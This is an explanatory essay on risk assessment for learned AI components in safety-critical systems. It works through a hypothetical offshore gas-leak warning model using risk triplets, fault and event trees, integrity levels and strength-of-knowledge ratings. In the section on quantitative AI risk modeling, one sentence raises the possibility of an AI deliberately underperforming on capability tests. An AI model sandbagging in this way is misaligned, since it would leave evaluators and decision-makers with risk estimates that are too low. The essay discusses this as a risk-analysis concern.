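# Risk assessment of AI in safety-critical systems and the strength of the knowledge behind it

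## Risk, uncertainty and knowledge when a learned model enters a hazardous system

Risk assessment means working out what can go wrong in an activity, how likely it is and how much harm would follow, so that someone can decide whether to go ahead and with which precautions. It matters most in safety-critical systems, where failure can cause death, serious injury or severe environmental damage, such as aircraft, medical devices, nuclear plants, and oil and gas installations. Companies have begun to put AI components into these systems. These components learn their behaviour from training data instead of following rules written by an engineer. In the petroleum industry, Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), of the Norwegian safety regulator Havtil, list uses such as spotting corrosion in images, planning maintenance and automating parts of drilling. Most of these AI systems advise an operator or engineer,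 but some have started to control a process more directly, under human supervision.

Anyone who assesses such a system should give the decision-maker a judgement of how large the risk is and explain how well founded that judgement is. The explanation can be short for a valve with decades of failure records, but an AI component needs a longer one, and specialists disagree about the form it should take.

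### A gas leak on a platform

On a hypothetical offshore platform that processes natural gas, detectors around the process area measure the concentration of gas in the air. A learned model combines their readings with wind and pressure data and displays a warning in the control room when the pattern resembles a leak, ideally before any single detector reaches its alarm limit. An operator reads the warning and decides whether to isolate the equipment. An automatic shutdown, written in ordinary code, reads the detectors directly and closes the valves when enough of them pass a fixed limit, whatever the model's output. Havtil's *AI on the fast track* asks for this kind of arrangement, in which unsafe conditions can be detected independently of the system that contains AI. The independence is only partial here, since a fouled detector would weaken both the model and the shutdown.

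Although the platform is imaginary, hydrocarbon leaks are a well-documented danger. In 1988 a leak on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, grew into a fire that killed more than 160 people. PSA's *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017), a memorandum from the regulator now called Havtil, lists that disaster beside a 2015 leak at the Gudrun field, which could have become a major accident "under marginally different circumstances".

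In safety engineering, the pressurised gas is a hazard, meaning a source of possible harm. The risk also depends on the safeguards against that hazard. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, two consultants who worked on nuclear safety, illustrated this with the ocean, which is the same hazard to a rowing boat and a large liner, although crossing it in the liner is much less risky because the safeguards are better. On the platform, the safeguards include barriers, which are technical, operational or organisational measures that prevent an accident or limit its consequences. PSA sums up the combination as "who does what with which equipment". The detectors and valves are technical elements, the operator's response to a warning is an operational element, and the trained person in a defined role is an organisational element.

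### Three questions about risk

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer to the first question is a scenario, *s*, to which the analyst attaches a probability, *p*, and a measure of damage, *x*. The risk is then the whole set of these triplets:

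R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Four decades later, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still defines risk by the same questions, which its *Probabilistic risk analysis* calls the risk triplet. A very short list for the platform might look like this.

| Scenario | Likelihood | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Gas leaks, the model warns, the operator isolates the equipment | p₁ | Small release, brief loss of production |
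| Gas leaks, the model gives no warning, the automatic shutdown works | p₂ | Larger release, no fire |
| Gas leaks, the model gives no warning, the shutdown fails, the gas ignites | p₃ | Deaths, loss of the platform |
| No gas leaks, the model warns anyway, the operator stops production | p₄ | Lost production, less trust in later warnings |
| Anything not listed above | p₅ | Unknown |

The last row is Kaplan and Garrick's answer to critics of a large American reactor study, who had objected that the list of possible accidents is endless, so any finite analysis leaves out scenarios nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick proposed grouping the omitted scenarios in one row and assigning it a probability like any other. Analysts always have at least the evidence that no such scenario has happened yet, since it would otherwise be on the list. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in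 the light of new evidence, then determines how far that fact should lower the figure. It should lower it a good deal after thousands of years of combined plant operation, but hardly at all after a few months with a new kind of component.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, two readings of probability

Some of the uncertainty on the platform comes from random variation in where leaks start, the wind and the pressure. Risk analysts call this aleatory uncertainty, which the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) illustrates with a coin flip. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing what share of the platform's leaks the model misses. Releasing small amounts of gas on purpose and counting the warnings would narrow the estimate of that share, but the wind on the day of the next real leak would remain as variable as before.

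Probability has two interpretations that roughly follow this division, and the *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes them. Let A be the event that the model gives no warning at the next leak. The probability of A can be a long-run frequency, which is the fraction of leaks the model would miss if the same situation were repeated indefinitely. That fraction is a property of the platform and the model, and it is generally unknown, so analysts can only estimate it. The probability can also be a degree of belief, which describes an assessor's uncertainty about A. The glossary explains that an assessor who states a probability of 0.02 is as unsure of A as of drawing a red ball from an urn in which two of every hundred balls are red.

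A degree of belief depends on the assessor's background knowledge. It is usually written P(A | K), the probability of A given K, where K is the data, models, assumptions and expert judgements behind the number. Kaplan and Garrick quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes to the effect that such a probability is subjective in that it describes a state of knowledge, but objective in that two ideal reasoners with the same background knowledge would have to assign the same number. Real assessors seldom share all of their background knowledge, and when two of them disagree about P(A | K), the reason is usually a difference in K.

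Two assessors can also agree on a probability and mean very different things by it. Suppose one has watched a long series of test releases on this platform and is practically certain that the model misses 2 percent of leaks. A colleague who has seen much less thinks it 90 percent likely that the model misses nothing and 10 percent likely that it has a hidden flaw and misses one leak in five. The colleague's probability of a miss on the next leak is also 2 percent, because 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Over ten leaks, however, the first assessor puts the chance of two or more misses at about 1.6 percent and the second at about 6.2 percent, a difference that someone told only "2 percent" cannot see.

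Kaplan and Garrick knew the problem from practice. Whenever they presented a result, someone would ask how confident they were in it, which sounds like asking how confident one is in one's own confidence. Their solution was to use both readings at once. The unknown frequency, φ, gets a probability distribution, p(φ), which is narrow for the first assessor and split in two for the colleague. The single figure for the next leak is the average over that distribution:

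P(A | K) = ∫ φ p(φ | K) dφ

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method, which is to state a probability as an interval. An assessor who puts the chance of an error between 25 and 50 percent judges it at least as likely as throwing two heads in a row with a fair coin, and at most as likely as throwing one.

Both devices give a decision-maker more information than the figure alone. But a distribution over φ depends on K as much as the average does. If both assessors assumed that the detectors would stay in their test positions, and the platform's operator later moves them, both distributions may be wrong, and no one could have detected this from their shape.

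### A risk and an assessor's description of it

Aven and colleagues distinguish risk from any description of it. In one of the definitions they accept, risk is the consequences of an activity and the uncertainties that go with them. A risk description is what an assessor writes down. It may be a set of triplets, an expected number of deaths per year, or the combination (C′, Q, K), where C′ is the specified consequences, Q is a measure of uncertainty about them (typically a probability), and K is the background knowledge, including a judgement of how strong it is. Wilson and colleagues make the same distinction for AI. They hold that nobody can perfectly predict a model's behaviour, whoever does the assessing, but that any measurement of the resulting risk depends on how someone made it.

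Kaplan and Garrick had instead treated risk as relative to the observer, arguing that the supposed absolute risk is "somebody else's perceived risk". They recall a case in Los Angeles in which people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said reaching inside carried no risk, while anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky.

In practice the two camps are closer than this suggests, since both make the description of risk depend on what the assessor knows. They differ in how they treat what the assessor has left out. If risk exists apart from its description, an undiscovered flaw in the gas model is already part of the risk to the crew, and a list of triplets can be seriously incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick's definition can include the flaw only through the leftover row and whatever probability the assessor gave that row.

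Official definitions divide along similar lines. Machinery and medical-device standards follow the international ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Steimers and Schneider (2022) adopt this definition for occupational safety in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*. Since 2015, Norwegian petroleum regulations have described risk as the consequences of the activities, with associated uncertainty. According to Lootz and colleagues, this clarification was made because Havtil kept meeting companies that looked only at probabilities and consequences, which assumes fairly stable, well-known processes with plenty of incident reports to learn from.

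### What changes when behaviour is learned

An AI component undermines those assumptions. According to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), the root of the difference is that data essentially determine a learned component's behavior, while instructions determine a classical algorithm's.

The specification for the automatic shutdown might require the valves to close if two detectors in the same area pass the limit. An inspector can trace that rule into the code, and a tester can try readings just under and just over the limit. The gas model has no such rule. Its requirement is something like "warn early of leaks and stay quiet otherwise", and the thousands of labelled examples in its training data specify the rest. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by a British consultancy for the UK's nuclear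 regulator, points out that this is close to unavoidable, because if engineers could state the right output for every input, they could probably do without AI. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) adds that many of these systems work in surroundings that nobody can specify completely, which leaves a gap between what the designers intend and what they can write down. For example, the gas model's requirement doesn't settle whether a slow rise on one detector in still air counts as a leak or a dirty sensor. Whoever labelled the training data decided this case by case, perhaps inconsistently, and a verifier has no independent text to check the answer against.

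A learned model also changes the nature of a system's failures. Delseny and colleagues call learning algorithms fundamentally stochastic. Adelard holds that an AI component's failures are in principle systematic, like those of other software, but that it is more practical to treat them as random because engineers cannot work out which inputs will cause them. The two statements are consistent if the first describes training and the second describes use. Training involves chance, but once it is over, an ordinary fixed model always gives the same output for the same readings, and only the readings vary. The rate at which the gas model misses leaks therefore depends on both the model and the leaks that occur.

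The leaks that matter most are those with the least data. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, a paper from the Norwegian energy company Equinor, observe that plants produce plenty of data from normal operation and very little from abnormal events. According to Adelard, a learned model is also more likely to behave unexpectedly on inputs with few counterparts in its training data, for instance when another component has failed. A leak in a storm with one detector out of action would produce such an input, at the time when the crew would most want a warning. Testers cannot safely fill the gaps by reasoning from similar cases, because the model's output may change sharply between inputs that look almost alike.

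Performance can also change after approval. The gas model may be unchanged since its last test while the platform around it changes, for example when a new well brings gas of a different composition or technicians replace the old detectors with a more sensitive type. The result is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. An AI component therefore needs continuous monitoring. Lootz and colleagues contrast distribution shift with traditional hazards, which stay fairly stable once a company has dealt with them, provided the surroundings do not change.

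An engineer who corrects one line of the shutdown code can usually work out which cases the correction affects. But retraining the gas model to fix false alarms in high wind can also change how it responds to leaks in calm weather. Adelard explains that such a change affects behaviour across all inputs, so all the testing must be repeated. Background knowledge about the old version only partly applies to the new one. Models that keep learning during operation are even harder to assess, and Adelard mostly leaves them aside because it is probably infeasible to show that every possible change is safe.

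Experience might make up for some of this, but so far there is little of it. Norway has tracked the number and severity of precursor events in its petroleum industry since 1999, and both companies and the regulator investigate near misses. Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* reports that, in 2025, nobody in that industry had reported an incident involving AI to the regulator or investigated one, and there were no criteria for reporting them. Without such criteria, the lack of reports and investigations is weak evidence of safety. By the Bayesian reasoning above, a clean record lowers the probability of an accident only to the extent that someone would have noticed and recorded the trouble. If the gas model had given no warning of a small leak last winter and the automatic shutdown had dealt with it, the logbook might show a successful shutdown and nothing about the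 model. Ringstad and colleagues do, however, note reports of deaths associated with AI in manufacturing, healthcare and transport.

How much this weakens an assessment depends on the model. Delseny and colleagues rate simple linear models as easy to interpret but poor at complex problems. They rate deep neural networks as effective on large inputs such as images, but note that they need many parameters. A platform with a dozen detectors might manage with a model small enough for an engineer to read. Lootz and colleagues consider it essential to choose a transparent model early where people will rely on it in safety-critical decisions, though Steimers and Schneider warn that such models are often less accurate. An assessor may therefore have to choose between a model that misses fewer leaks in tests and one whose misses are easier to foresee.

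### What to report besides a probability

If the assessor of the gas model arrives at a figure of 2 percent, specialists differ on what else the decision-makers should be told. In the tradition of Kaplan and Garrick, the assessor reports the full set of scenarios and consequences, with a probability distribution wherever a frequency is uncertain. Terje Aven, who led the work on the glossary, and other risk scientists want the probability reported with the background knowledge behind it, and the strength of that knowledge rated as weak, moderate or strong. Specialists in assurance cases ask for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe, although *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) concedes that such arguments generally end in a yes-or-no claim and leave the decision-maker unsure how much to trust it. Ringstad and colleagues want the assessor to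 describe the whole system of people, barriers and organisation, because the harm from a missed leak depends on the operator, the shutdown and the company that maintains both.

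## Describing the risk by probability and consequence

Engineers were already putting numbers on accident scenarios when Kaplan and Garrick defined risk as a set of triplets. The 1975 study of American reactors was the first to do so systematically, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). Its methods gained ground after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that older analyses had struggled to predict. In *The Increasing Risks of Risk Assessment*, Johnson (2018) notes that likelihood and consequence have guided the use of limited safety resources for more than forty years, but finds both hard to reason about when a control system must handle new situations using old training data.

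### What numbers make possible

Numbers let people compare different kinds of risk and check them against a limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, convert this to one event in about 114,000 aircraft years. For a minor failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, the limit is once in a thousand flight hours, according to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025). An engineer can check a calculated frequency against these acceptance criteria, but can't do so with a rating of "low".

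The company can also add and compare the frequencies of accidents from different hazards. If gas leaks cause 0.0001 fatal accidents a year on the platform and helicopter flights cause 0.0003, the crew faces 0.0004 a year in total, and the company can see that safer flights might save more lives than a better gas model.

Assessors can then correct the figures from experience. Murray and colleagues give the example of a forecast that AI will multiply the damage from cyberattacks by ten. If yearly losses stay flat, the forecasters have good reason to review their estimates, whereas almost any outcome could fit a forecast of "significant" damage. On the platform, suppose an assessor's initial belief about the gas model carries the same weight as ten test releases with one miss. The crew then releases small amounts of gas twenty times, and the model misses five of them. Bayes' theorem gives a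 new estimate of (1 + 5) / (10 + 20), or 20 percent, up from 10 percent.

Supporters of this approach also hold that an assessor can express any doubt as a probability, including doubt about the analysis itself. They argue that assessors whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be led into bets that are sure to lose money. For example, someone might think it 60 percent likely that the model will catch the next leak and also 60 percent likely that it will miss it. That person should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar after a catch and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar after a miss. Exactly one ticket will win, so the buyer spends $1.20 and gets back $1. On this view, a lack of data is no reason to withhold a number, since an assessor who knows little can state a wide distribution.

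### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes. On the platform, the unwanted event could be that gas keeps flowing after a leak. This happens only if both the warning route and the automatic shutdown fail, so the analyst joins those two failures with an AND gate. Any one of several causes can produce each failure, so the analyst joins the causes with OR gates. The warning route fails if dirt blocks the detectors, the model gives a wrong result from good data or the operator doesn't act. The shutdown fails if dirt blocks the detectors, its logic has a fault or a valve sticks.

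The analyst then looks for the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that cause the unwanted event. Most of the platform's cut sets contain two failures, such as a misreading by the model and a stuck valve. Blocked detectors are a cut set on their own because they disable both routes, even if the valves are well maintained.

If the failures are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of the probabilities below it. At an OR gate it is

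1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If the shutdown's logic fails in 1 of every 1,000 demands and a valve sticks in 9 of every 1,000, the shutdown fails in very nearly 1 of every 100, as long as the detectors are clean.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* describes how aircraft engineers work down a fault tree to divide the allowed probability of a failure among the components, then back up the tree to confirm that the components together stay within it. A learned model on board would need its own share of that allowed probability.

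An event tree runs forward from an initiating event, such as a leak, and branches wherever a barrier can work or fail. According to Touzet and colleagues, analysts typically use event trees together with fault trees, which supply the failure probabilities for the safety systems in the event tree.

### The gas leak in numbers

Suppose the platform has 0.1 leaks a year, the model misses 1 leak in 10 and the shutdown fails 1 time in 100. To keep the tree small, suppose also that the operator acts on every warning and that every leak nobody isolates ends in a fatal accident, which is pessimistic because some leaks never ignite. The accident frequency is then

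0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

or one accident in 10,000 years. This calculation treats the two failures as independent, although the model and the shutdown read the same detectors. If the shutdown fails in 1 of every 5 leaks that the model misses, the frequency becomes

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002 per year

or one accident in 500 years, which is twenty times as often.

| Path through the event tree | Per year, independent failures | Per year, shared detectors |
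|---|---|---|
| Leak, model warns, operator isolates the equipment | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Leak, no warning, shutdown works | 0.0099 | 0.008 |
| Leak, no warning, shutdown fails | 0.0001 | 0.002 |

The last factor should have been a conditional probability, the chance that the shutdown fails given that the model has missed the leak. It is easy to use the shutdown's general failure rate of 1 in 100 instead, because that figure may come from good records. But technicians who test the logic and valves with clean detectors would never see the shared failure. If the detectors cause one-fifth of the missed leaks, which is 2 percent of all leaks, the shutdown must fail in at least 1 of every 50 real leaks, so the 1 in 100 can't be right for them.

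The choice between the two figures also affects what the company should buy. If the failures are independent, valves and logic that fail half as often would halve the accident frequency. If blocked detectors cause most of the shutdown's failures, better valves would reduce the frequency very little, and the company should buy separate detectors for the shutdown instead.

An assessor who is unsure which figure applies can include that doubt in the calculation. With 90 percent confidence that the failures are independent, the expected frequency is

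0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.00029 per year

More than two-thirds of this total comes from the possibility the assessor considers unlikely. Spending a week checking how the detectors fail could therefore be more useful than spending it refining any other number in the tree.

### Integrity levels

Companies that build automatic shutdowns generally work to IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, or to a related standard for their own industry. Under IEC 61508, each safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The level corresponds to an average probability of failure on demand for functions that are rarely needed, such as an emergency shutdown, and to a rate of dangerous failures per hour for functions that operate often or constantly. The software company itemis lists the bands for each level as follows.

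| Level | Failure probability on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each band includes its lower limit but not its upper one. The platform's shutdown, at exactly 1 in 100, therefore reaches only SIL 1, and the gas model, which misses 1 leak in 10, falls just short of SIL 1. In its overview of the standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) shows a safety-related system as input devices such as sensors, a controller and output devices, so blocked detectors count as failures of the shutdown just as much as a stuck valve does.

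An engineer finds the safety integrity level (SIL) a function needs by comparing how often it will have to act with how many accidents are tolerable. *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, by the automation equipment maker Omron, gives these two inputs. Suppose the company tolerates 0.0005 leak accidents a year. If it ignores the gas model, the shutdown must handle 0.1 leaks a year and may fail in at most 0.0005 / 0.1 = 0.005 of them, which requires SIL 2. If the company counts on the model to catch nine leaks in ten, the shutdown must handle only 0.01 leaks a year and may fail in 5 percent of them, which SIL 1 can satisfy. The existing shutdown is good enough only if the company counts on the model. But with shared detectors, the shutdown would fail in 20 percent of the leaks the model misses, four times the 5 percent allowed.

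The bands are also limited to random hardware failures, according to itemis, and nobody can meaningfully assess faults in a specification or in software by probability. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) likewise says the standard requires a maximum failure probability for random faults and further methods to avoid systematic errors. Software developers therefore meet a higher SIL by using more rigorous techniques, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains, rather than by measuring how often the software fails. A SIL for the shutdown's code mostly indicates how carefully people specified, wrote and checked it.

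The gas model's failures fit neither category well. They are systematic, but a code review would not find them. Treating them as random, as Adelard suggests, gives the probability of 1 in 10 that the event tree needs. That estimate is reliable only to the extent that the test leaks resemble real ones, and smaller probabilities take more tests to support. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* reports major limitations in applying established safety techniques to AI.

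### AI with no failure record

Researchers have recently adapted these methods to general-purpose AI, models that people can apply to many tasks. These models have no failure record comparable to a valve's, and some of the worst scenarios have no precedent. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers can assess a power network by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers, but that modern AI doesn't divide into parts in this way.

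Their assessors therefore begin with the AI system's characteristics. These are its capabilities, its specialised knowledge and its affordances, which are the tools, access and surroundings that let it act. The assessors also go through the areas of life that it could damage. For each item they write scenarios that lead step by step to a harm, drawing on test results, theory, historical parallels and their own judgement. They place the harm on a six-level scale, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and the likelihood on a nine-level scale of odds that runs from between 1:1 and 1:10 down to beyond one in a trillion. A fixed table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. To estimate a likelihood, they can multiply the steps of a scenario:

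P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, as in the corrected gas calculation. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer broad bands because exact figures for unprecedented events would be falsely precise. But the uncertainty grows when assessors multiply the bands. If they know the probability of each of three steps only to within a factor of ten, the product could lie anywhere within a factor of a thousand.

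Expert judgement fills most of the gaps in the data, so the method relies heavily on written records. Assessors must record their assumptions, the quality of their evidence and how much the result would change if a critical assumption did. Team members estimate separately, compare their reasoning where the estimates differ widely, and keep the highest estimate that still seems justified. The final report card also shows the highest risk level in each group of scenarios.

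Choosing the highest value guards against underestimating the risk, but it gives ten serious scenarios the same overall score as one. A separate table does count the scenarios. The scores are also hard to compare with those from other industries because, according to Touzet and colleagues, probabilistic analysts there use best estimates and try neither to overstate nor to understate the risk.

Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, use numerical ranges instead of bands. They developed their method on cyberattacks in which criminals or states use language models. To calculate the yearly risk, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

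| Step | What goes in | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios | Lists of attackers, targets and attack methods; past incidents | None needed yet |
| 2. Break each scenario into factors | The sequence of events in an attack | None needed yet |
| 3. Estimate the risk without AI | Historical rates, case studies, incident reports | Data where they exist, with expert review |
| 4. Choose indicators of AI ability | Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks | Test results |
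| 5. Estimate how AI changes each factor | Benchmark tasks and the figures from step 3 | Human experts, or language models in their place |
| 6. Combine the factors | The ranges from the earlier steps | Computer simulation |

Even step 3 involves a good deal of judgement. To check whether expert review would catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer in one field.

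Step 5 relies almost entirely on expert estimates because there is no direct record of how much an AI of a given ability helps an attacker. The researchers show experts a benchmark task and ask how likely an attack step is to succeed if the attackers have an AI that reliably solves this task but usually fails at anything harder. The experts do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. They answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them, each time giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range.

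A single risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also had a language model make estimates in the roles of five different security specialists. Its estimates from two benchmarks that measure similar abilities were within 3.6 percentage points of each other, and its results closely followed those of one of two groups of human experts. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, both methods could be wrong.

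In step 6, the researchers carry the uncertainty through to the result by turning each expert's range into a probability distribution. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws one value for every factor, calculates the risk and repeats this many times. Each round uses a single expert's values, so the simulation preserves patterns such as one expert's pessimism about every factor. The factors form a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which, where analysts can include a shared cause such as the attacker's skill. The result is a distribution of yearly damage, from which a decision-maker can read the chance that losses will exceed a given sum.

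This distribution omits some important uncertainties. The experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about average values, so Murray and colleagues expect the method to understate the risk where rare, extreme losses dominate. For simplicity, they also give zero probability to any route to a successful attack that they did not model, whereas Kaplan and Garrick would have included a row for such routes. Every scenario also relies on tests of what the AI can do, so all the estimates would be too low if the testers failed to bring out its full ability or the AI deliberately underperformed. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to matter more than any other parameter once someone adds it to the network. Like the platform's blocked detectors, it would invalidate several parts of the calculation at once.

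### Whether every doubt has a number

Like ISO/IEC Guide 51, the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The philosophers Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati of the Politecnico di Milano object, in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, that people often can't meaningfully quantify the uncertainty about AI in use. They contrast this uncertainty with rolling a fair die, where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known. Many people could foresee that someone would use code-writing models to produce malware, for example, but the philosophers see no clear way to assign this a probability before the models are in wide use. Other uses may be entirely unforeseen. They call such situations severe uncertainty, and distinguish them from milder doubts that an assessor can express with intervals or with probabilities of probabilities.

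A company can still reduce a risk that it cannot quantify. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, divide risk into the hazard, the exposure of people and property to it, and their vulnerability. The platform's owner could limit exposure by trying out the gas model with a smaller crew on board, and limit vulnerability by improving the escape routes. For general-purpose AI, Zanotti et al. suggest starting with a small number of users, but admit that some dangers may appear only at large scale.

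Their objection applies less strongly to the gas model than to a chatbot. They accept that assessors may be able to estimate the risk of some AI systems, such as those that use symbolic techniques, in controlled settings. The gas model has one task and a known crew around it. But it is also opaque and has a short record, two of the reasons they give for severe uncertainty.

A defender of probability can reply that a decision implies some probability anyway. Suppose separate detectors for the shutdown would cost $2 million a year, and the company values avoiding an accident at $5 billion. The new detectors would prevent about 0.0019 accidents a year, worth $9.5 million, if failures are currently shared, and none if failures are already independent. If the company weighs costs against expected benefits and declines to buy the detectors, it is acting as if the chance of shared failures were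 below 2 / 9.5, or about 21 percent. If it wrote that figure down, the crew's representatives could at least ask where it came from.

This is a good reason to state a probability, but it doesn't make the probability trustworthy. Refusing to buy the detectors implies only a probability below 21 percent. A company with a different rule, such as guarding against the worst plausible case, might buy them without settling on any probability. Touzet and colleagues favour numbers and treat experts' probabilities as degrees of belief that can be revised with new evidence, but they also warn that people give figures too much weight, especially when the figures look precise.

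They also find that established industries combine probabilities with fixed requirements. Nuclear regulators require a plant to withstand a set list of severe accidents, and an aircraft must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines will stay watertight, does not use probabilistic assessments for certification, because nobody can verify them. The platform's owner could similarly require the shutdown to work with no warning from the model and one detector blocked, regardless of how likely that is.

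If the decision does depend on a number, the expected 0.00029 accidents a year would fall within the company's limit of 0.0005, even though the assessor sees a 1 in 10 chance that the true frequency is four times the limit. For high-stakes decisions about AI, Touzet and colleagues recommend presenting a family of risk curves. These would show both possible frequencies, but not how well founded the 1 in 10 probability is.

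## Adding the strength of knowledge to the risk description

Terje Aven and Roger Flage, risk researchers at the University of Stavanger in Norway, want the decision-maker to know what a probability is based on. An assessor who puts the chance of shared detector failures at 1 in 10, for example, may have inspected the detectors for a month or made a quick guess.

### The same number on different knowledge

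Suppose two components on the platform both have an estimated failure probability on demand of 0.001. One is a common type of valve, for which operators have recorded 30,000 demands and 30 failures. The other is a new AI component that detects smoke in camera images, and its 0.001 is the guess of a few experts. Both would go into a fault tree as 0.001, and nobody reading the tree could tell which estimate was based on recorded failures.

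New evidence makes the difference obvious. Suppose each component fails once in its next ten tests. The valve's estimate goes from 30 / 30,000 to 31 / 30,010, which is still about 0.001. If the experts' guess carries the same weight as 100 demands with 0.1 failures, the smoke detector's estimate becomes (0.1 + 1) / (100 + 10), or 0.01, which is ten times the original figure. A company that left out a backup because of the original figure could still defend that decision for the valve, but not for the smoke detector.

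The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), a guide to which Aven was a key contributor, illustrates the same point with two coins. Most people would give heads a probability of 0.5 both for an ordinary coin and for a possibly abnormal one they are not allowed to see, but symmetry and long experience support only the first figure.

*Risk assessment and risk management* (Aven, 2016) describes a simple way to report the difference. The assessor gives a pair, (P, SoK), where P is the probability and SoK is a qualitative rating of the strength of knowledge that supports it. The valve would get (0.001, strong) and the smoke detector (0.001, weak).

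### Consequences, uncertainty and background knowledge

This proposal is based on the definition of risk as the consequences of an activity and the uncertainty about them, which Flage and Aven (2009) write as (C, U) in *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis*. On the platform, C is any leaks next year and the harm they do, and U is the fact that nobody yet knows what these will be. Flage and Aven leave probability out of the definition because they treat it as only a tool for expressing that uncertainty.

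An assessor who wants to describe the risk has to make choices, which turn (C, U) into the triplet (C′, Q, K). For the gas model it could look like this:

- C′, the specified consequences: the number of fatal leak accidents next year.
- Q, the measure of uncertainty: an expected frequency of 0.0001 accidents a year.
- K, the background knowledge: test results for the model, failure records for the valves, the structure of the event tree, and assumptions such as that the operator acts on every warning, together with a rating of how strong all this is.

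C′ is narrower than C. If a false warning leads to an evacuation in which someone breaks a leg, the injury is part of C, but an assessor who counts only fatal leak accidents leaves it out of C′. Aven also allows Q to be purely qualitative.

Flage and Aven hold that a probability is not uncertain once the assessor has fixed the background knowledge K. It measures how strongly the assessor believes something given K, and the remaining uncertainty is about the world. In their example, an analyst needs the probability that a gas leak in an offshore compressor module will ignite, but the only available model of how the gas spreads is very crude, and the analyst has little confidence in it. They think the analyst should report the probability without error bars and list the spread of the gas beside it as an "uncertainty factor", meaning something in the background knowledge that could prove wrong.

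Flage and Aven therefore disagree with Kaplan and Garrick, who gave an unknown frequency its own probability distribution. They think that talk of a true but unknown probability makes results hard to communicate, and *Black Swans* adds that no physical law requires a large leak every so many years. Their objection has some force for learned models, because the share of leaks that the gas model misses is stable only while the leaks, the detectors and the rest of the platform stay much the same. While they do, it is reasonable to treat the share as a frequency and estimate it from tests.

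A company can therefore reduce risk without changing any probability. Suppose the crew tests the gas model in winter for the first time and finds that it still misses 1 leak in 10. The event tree gives the same accident frequency, so a cost-benefit calculation based only on that frequency would show no gain. Flage and Aven would count the smaller uncertainty as a possible reduction in risk.

### Four criteria

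Flage and Aven rate the background knowledge by considering the phenomena and models, the data, the assumptions and the agreement among experts. They originally graded uncertainty as minor, moderate or significant. Later users, including Wilson and colleagues, reverse the scale and rate knowledge as strong, moderate or weak.

| Criterion | Strong, if all of these hold | Weak, if any one of these holds |
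|---|---|---|
| Phenomena and models | Assessors understand the phenomena well, and the models predict them accurately enough | Assessors understand the phenomena poorly, and models are missing or predict badly |
| Data | Plenty of reliable data | No data, or unreliable data |
| Assumptions | Very reasonable | Strong simplifications |
| Experts | Broad agreement | No agreement |

Everything in between is moderate, for instance when assessors understand a phenomenon well but have only a crude model of it.

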